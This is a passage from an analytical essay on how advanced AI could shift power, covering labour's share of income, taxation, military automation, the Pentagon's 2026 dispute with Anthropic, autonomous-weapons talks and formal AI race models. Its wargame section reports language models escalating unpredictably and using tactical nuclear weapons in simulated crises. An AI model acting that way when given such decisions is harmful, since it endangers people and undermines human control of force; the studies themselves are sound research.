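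Drago and Laine quote a more useful comparison, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Oman's Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the money. Infant mortality there was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010.

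Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states to prevent revolt when the threat is credible, as most of the Gulf monarchies did, and keep the money when they feel safe. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-rich autocrat. He could spot nearly every plot through surveillance, use drones against an uprising, and withdraw the benefits once he felt secure.

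Democracies have a better record. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians have one of the highest standards of living in the world. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the country's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and a watchful press.

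The United States was a democracy long before it had AI companies, as Norway was before it had oil, so Norway may be a better guide to America's future than Equatorial Guinea. But about 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army. Norway therefore still needs its people, as every democracy so far has. Bad government may also be partly a cause of reliance on oil, because bad government can keep other industries from developing.

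### Workers, soldiers and the vote

A historical version of the argument is that rulers shared power when they needed more people on their side. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel outline it in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise, and they then gained political power. Carvalho adds that the rich countries created pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance to prevent socialist revolution.

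War may have had a similar effect. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons and chariots dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and once armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, power spread and economic inequality fell. In 1918, after years of relying on conscripts and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30.

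The general theory is that a state can't freely choose how to treat its people, because it must compete with other states. In the industrial age, educated and fairly free citizens made a country stronger. If AI breaks that connection, a government that spends heavily on its citizens could be at a disadvantage.

The need for people's work doesn't fully explain their political power, though. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without the pressure of a great war. Retired people do little paid work and no fighting, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. But they have allies in their working relatives, who expect to grow old too. A whole population without work would have no such allies and would have to rely on the vote alone.

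### When do workers gain from more capital?

How income divides between workers and owners depends on how easily machines can stand in for people. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and data centres, L is labour, and *a* is the weight of capital. The number ρ (rho) measures how well capital can replace labour, up to a maximum of 1 for perfect replacement. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how much firms change their mix of capital and labour when relative prices change. With ρ = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, so when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 2% more equipment per worker.

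If employers compete for workers, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is (1 − a)L^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying this by L and dividing by Y gives labour's share of income:

(1 − a)L^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

If *a* is 0.4 and K and L both start at 1, labour initially gets 60%. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold, labour's share falls to 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or 13%, when ρ = 0.5, but rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6), or 99%, when ρ = −1.

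| ρ | Elasticity | Labour's share | Output, compared with the start | Wage, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | infinite | 1.5% | 41 times | no change |

When ρ is −1, machines are nearly useless without people to run them, so adding many more machines makes people's work more valuable. The owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn under 3% of what they earned before. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of desert oases who all keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp. They have far more water to sell but make less money from it.

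Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. With ρ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in capital raises wages to 4.6 times their starting level, while labour's share falls sharply. But these richer workers have less bargaining power. A strike by every worker would have cut output by 84% at the start, compared with only 24% after the rise in capital.

Wages would fall outright only if something else also changed. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that AI could increase the supply of labour faster than that of capital, and that landowners could take a growing share of income if land became the scarce input. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on before 2045.

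Past evidence points to a negative ρ. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. Owners' share of income in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. But those figures come from a world where people had to build, run and repair the machines. If AI and robots can do all of that, more capital no longer makes workers scarce.

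A single kind of work could keep wages high if the economy couldn't do without it and machines couldn't do it. People might go on wanting human nurses or musicians, for example. Trammell and Patel answer that machines could prevent wages from staying high this way without taking every such job, by offering an alternative close enough that customers don't spend a growing share of their money on the human version as everything else gets cheaper.

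They therefore expect labour's share to fall towards zero eventually. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share may stop well short of 100%. He argues that capital keeps accumulating only while the next machine earns enough to pay savers for waiting and cover its own loss of value, and fast progress makes machines lose value quickly. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. Once returns drop below that, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

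That is a good objection to the claim about zero, but workers could still lose much of their power. Workers who earned 20% of national income would matter much less to a government than workers who earn 60%.

### What do the job figures show so far?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

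This is consistent with Drago and Laine's first stage, in which firms cut back on junior workers before anyone else. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026) note in *What is really happening to jobs?* that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

Other economists point to causes besides AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates.

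The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young people with and without degrees. Graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, yet unemployment has risen in both groups over the last three years, so the institute doubts that AI is behind the weak job market. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a weak economy could raise unemployment among all young people while AI widens the gap between occupations.

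Deming's explanation is harder to rule out, because many computer jobs are both easy to do from home and exposed to AI. The early fall in hiring suggests that AI did not start the trend. But the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026, long after the pandemic's switch to remote work, and that growth is easier to explain if AI now contributes to it.

The blog Conversable Economist (2026) noted in July that unemployment among recent graduates was still only a little over 5%. Employers may need fewer beginners than before, but both they and governments still need workers.

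### Who owns the capital?

If income shifted from work to capital, people would depend on what they owned. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses aren't used to make computers, robots or energy.

Company shares are more likely to gain from AI, and a small part of the population owns most of them. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the next 9% owned 39%. The next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. AI start-ups often stay private for years, which keeps most small savers from investing in them. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

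Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

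Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising from there unless governments act. They draw on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich pull further ahead in each generation because they save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages and lowered returns, but will probably be right once machines can replace workers.

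Poor countries could lose their best route to wealth. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machinery makes underused workers much more productive. That advantage would disappear if labour came to add little to production. Income from natural resources would not make up for it, since it is only about 5% of the world's total.

Zvi Mowshowitz isn't bothered by inequality as such. He writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily let other people own galaxies if he and his family had a thousand times their current wealth and never aged. He worries more that great wealth turns into political power, and he expects AI, rather than the rich, to end up with most of the capital.

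### Would a small tax be enough?

If output grows tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as everyone together earns today. Shared equally, that would give each person today's average income, which is more than most people get now. Governments in rich countries already collect around a third of national income in tax, so a 10% rate isn't extreme. Mowshowitz also thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, if people stay in control and can enforce it.

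Replacing lost wages is harder while the economy is still changing. If labour's share halved from 60% to 30% while output grew by only a fifth, wages would fall from 60 to 36 for every 100 of original output, and replacing the missing 24 would take a fifth of the new output. The government would have to raise this money while its revenue from wage taxes was shrinking. Drago and Laine think the explosive growth that could fund a generous basic income will require general-purpose robots, which may arrive after AI has replaced many office workers.

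The choice of tax matters too. Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that savers who require a fixed after-tax return will save less, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. In the example with ρ = 0.5, a tax of about 5% on capital's earnings would eventually halve the capital stock and cut wages by a quarter. Workers would be about 7% worse off even if they received all the revenue.

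This result depends on savers being completely unwilling to accept a lower return. It also applies only to taxes on capital, and a government could tax consumption instead. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model of an automated economy. They still favour taxing capital, because a consumption tax would let ownership of the machines, and the power that comes with it, become more concentrated.

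Competition between countries is harder to solve. Owners can move new investment to wherever taxes are lowest, and robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor reinvests all returns in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. This gives each government a reason to undercut the others' taxes, as in other races to the bottom, and only a common rule would remove that reason.

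Big countries have forced tax havens to back down. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they hid American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But Switzerland was small, and in an automated economy the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, so that the others could no longer threaten it.

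Someone would still have to make governments levy the tax. Mowshowitz doubts that voters could, once they had neither economic nor military importance. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that people who aren't needed for production can still have power because they can cause destruction, and that a society could deliberately let many people keep a safe amount of that power. They compare this to going to the gym, which people took up after their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

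Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that a biological weapon, the essay's example of destructive power, threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, a government would have a reason to want fewer people. His reply is convincing about violence, but it doesn't show that elections and courts would stop working as soon as labour lost its value.

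Drago and Laine don't expect good institutions alone to be enough. They want developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive, so that governments continue to need those people. Trammell and Patel think this can't work permanently, because higher wages make it more profitable to build machines that replace workers. But it could delay that replacement. Norwegians firmly controlled their government before the oil money arrived, and voters who want a legal claim on AI income likewise have the best chance of getting one while a strike would still do economic damage.

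## How does military rivalry weaken limits on AI?

Military AI could weaken soldiers' influence over the state, just as automation could weaken workers' influence. Military AI also makes it harder to keep the rule that a person must approve each use of deadly force. A commander who values that rule may still give it up if he expects an enemy who doesn't follow it to shoot first.

Once switched on, a lethal autonomous weapon can choose a target and attack it without further human intervention. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who switched it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

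### When does a human check become a handicap?

Navies automated the last stage of ship defence decades ago because their crews had too little time. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears 25 kilometres away arrives in 36 seconds. If the crew spends 20 of those seconds confirming that it is hostile, they have 16 left to shoot it down.

The closer the contest, the more a delay for checks reduces a side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B hunt each other with equally good drones, and whoever fires first wins. A may be ready to fire up to 10 seconds before B or up to 10 seconds after, with every gap equally likely, so each side wins half the time. If A alone adds five seconds for a person to approve the shot, it wins only when it would otherwise have been ready more than five seconds before B, which happens a quarter of the time. The same delay matters much less in a slower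 contest.

| Largest possible gap between the two sides | A's chance of winning with a five-second check |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25% |
| 1 minute | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 49.6% |

In the fastest contest, A raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points if it drops its human check, whether or not B keeps its own. If both drop the check, each is back to winning half the time, but neither has a person to catch mistakes. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, unless the mistakes are harmful enough to outweigh the gain. A machine might shoot down an airliner or start a war that neither government wanted.

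Each side must also guess what limits the other keeps. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval, which may depend on a software setting. A commander who can't find out has a reason to assume that the rival's drones don't wait, as in the security dilemma. The rules can also keep requiring human approval after it has stopped being useful. An officer who approves 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each, and may do little more than accept what the system proposes.

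Even a government that takes control of AI for safety could alarm its rivals. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the United States takes over AI development because it fears a catastrophe. Other governments might then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind.

### Could two automated systems escalate before anyone intervened?

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that accidents in automated warfare could spiral out of control before people could step in. If two countries' systems each answer the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger, the response after 25 moves is more than ten times as strong as the first move. Officials making one move a day would have over three weeks to notice the pattern and telephone each other, while machines making one move a second would reach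 that point in 25 seconds.

The exchange would die out if both systems answered with slightly less force than they faced. But neither side can guarantee this alone. If A answers with 5% less force and B with 20% more, the exchange still grows by 14% each round.

Automated trading has already caused an accident of this kind. According to a report by two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, using a program that set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about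 200. The Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points before recovering much of the loss within minutes.

The slide in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange could pause every trader at once because it ran the market, but no comparable authority could pause two armies. Stock exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, whereas an air strike can't be undone. Physical warfare is usually slower than trading, though, because aircraft have to travel and ammunition runs out, so the comparison fits cyberattacks better.

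People have sometimes stopped a machine's mistake from going further. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, used information from outside the satellite system to judge the alarm false. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov's judgment was not the only barrier to war, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do if he had confirmed the attack.

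People are not always cautious, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962, out of radio contact and under attack from American depth charges. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. Historians dispute parts of this story. Arkhipov and Petrov each had at least a few minutes to think, but the crew of a ship under missile attack does not.

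### What do language models do in wargames?

In a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how AI systems might behave if governments asked them for decisions in a crisis. They had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

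Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' responses matched the experts' on much of the broad strategy, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them differently.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on an enemy's homeland were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the available concessions,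 which ranged from minor ones to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The deadline result is the most relevant to military rivalry, because competition creates deadlines. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Payne's games began in a crisis and offered a long list of nuclear options, no real people could die, and he had no human players for comparison. The models may have treated the scenario as only a game. These studies provide evidence about the harm that delegating decisions to a model might cause, but little evidence about whether governments would put one in charge.

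### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic give up two limits on military use of its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while those terms were in force.

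That autumn the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In the department's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

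Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

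Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. This restriction protects people only as far as the law and the policy do, and the department can rewrite its policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clearer ban on domestic surveillance. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

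Like the firms in Critch's production web, Hegseth could replace a reluctant supplier, so Anthropic could keep its own promise but could not stop the Pentagon from getting autonomous weapons or surveillance tools elsewhere. The promise was also hard to enforce, because the restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

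It is less clear that fear of a foreign rival caused the dispute. Hegseth's memo puts speed ahead of caution, as the theory predicts. But his main complaint in February was that a company wanted a veto over military operations, and even a government with no rivals might object to that.

### What did the courts decide?

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. She also pointed out that the day after the department formally declared the company a risk, a Pentagon official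 emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation. It also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the judges as noting that the department had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

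Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If she is right, the ruling adds to the pressure on every supplier. A company that keeps a limit could lose its work for other military contractors as well as its Pentagon contract.

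The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

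A complete victory for Anthropic would remove the punishment but not restore the two limits. Judge Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

A common rule for armies would have to be a treaty. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next.

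States in the UN-backed talks agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A group of experts will recommend whether it should be. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that a binding treaty therefore remains possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions, although the existing laws of war still apply.

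Most governments wanted to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, and 163 states had backed a call to do so at the UN General Assembly in October. In Geneva, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The Guardian's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), blames Russia, which maintained its objections through an all-night session.

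Two of the strongest military powers resisted the rule, as one would expect if military competition were the obstacle. But talks like these could fail even without an intense rivalry, because the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. The 163 states could write their own treaty elsewhere, but it wouldn't bind the armies of states that didn't join.

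### Who controls nuclear weapons?

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control that decision.

Neither country gives up much by promising to keep a human in charge of missile launches. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a state with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after it has been hit. Letting a machine launch would save a few minutes that the state doesn't badly need, at the risk of starting a war because the machine mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack. Each side would want a human in charge whatever the other did, so the promise needs little enforcement.

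The 2024 statement included no means of verification. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each side can still use AI in the systems that inform that decision. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning is formally in control, but may have no independent way to check the warning, such as the ground radar Petrov had.

### Do armed forces want fewer limits?

Commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon they can't control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. Armies that lose their own pilots this way have a strong motive to test their systems and keep people involved.

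Amodei objected to autonomous warfare partly on these grounds, arguing that Claude would make too many mistakes. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in AI weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this account, the dispute was about who sets the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

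That is a reasonable demand from a government that answers to voters, and most people would not want software companies to decide how a war is fought. It would be more reassuring if the law already contained the limits Anthropic wanted. An army that believes it is losing also cares less about whether its weapons are reliable, and may accept a system that sometimes kills its own troops if the alternative is defeat.

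Some scholars think the phrase "arms race" makes matters worse. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued that the competition did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, a rapid build-up of weapons in which rivals spend far more than normal. He reasoned that military spending on AI was too small and that AI is a general technology with mostly civilian uses. But he worried that rivals would cut corners on safety and that the pace of battle would outrun human control. His objection to the name, and to the panic it can cause, does not remove the danger in the earlier example of the two drones.

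### Which limits have gone?

Most of the limits that have visibly gone were company promises. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI, though Google also stood to gain military contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon because the Pentagon, a customer, asked it to, but it refused to give up the last two when the Pentagon threatened it.

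Examples of governments repealing a rule that required human approval for every strike are harder to find, partly because few governments had such a rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person approves each target or only that a person carefully decides to switch the weapon on. The military could move from the first practice to the second without changing the directive. Outsiders might not notice, because public information often doesn't show how large a role people played in a particular attack.

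## When does racing pay, according to the formal models?

Like the two sides in the drone contest, AI developers have to weigh the advantage of dropping a safeguard against the harm a disaster would do them. The payoff tables for developers A and B assumed a score for each outcome. Formal race models calculate these scores from the size of the prize, the danger and what competitors know about one another. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI, so the models are better at showing which conditions matter than at predicting how likely a disaster is.

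### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so at a level of 0.7 there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

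When the teams differ little in skill, the one that takes the fewest precautions tends to win. When they differ a lot, a skilled team can usually win while being careful.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

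Suppose *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises that chance by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team gains *e* if the AI is its own. The benefit of the cut is therefore *d* × *se*/μ. The cost is *d*/*n*, because the team wins with probability 1/*n* and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster by *d*. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

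*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero, because each team then does best by taking full precautions.

The race is more dangerous when competitors know more about capabilities than when they know nothing. Suppose they all know each other's capabilities, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up gets nothing if it loses, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win. The leader can stay in front only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could be completely safe. The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2.

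| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

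The teams choose their safety levels once, so none of them can respond when a rival cuts safety. The team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety decides the race when two teams are otherwise tied.

### What if winning also takes luck?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model but let the lower score win sometimes. Between two states, the leader's chance of winning is

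1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time, so a state gains little by cutting its safety level by that much. If *m* is 10, the same lead wins 88% of the time, and the temptation is much greater.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that races become more decisive as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly well. They spent heavily on the project and later tested the bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is consistent with the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would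 by itself explain the secrecy and the hurry.

Luck also affects whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn they are far apart can race less hard, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope of catching up, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making all capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private if *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time, and safer if the race is less decisive.

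They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so its mistaken belief can't have been the only cause of the race.

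A race is also more dangerous if the loser's experiments can cause the disaster. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower if both states' precautions matter equally than if only the winner's matter. The exception is when the danger is so low that both choose full safety in either case. Being careful still lowers a state's chance of winning, but now it removes only half of the risk.

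A laggard's behavior may depend on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that model, a wider gap between leader and laggard makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

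### When can two companies hold each other back?

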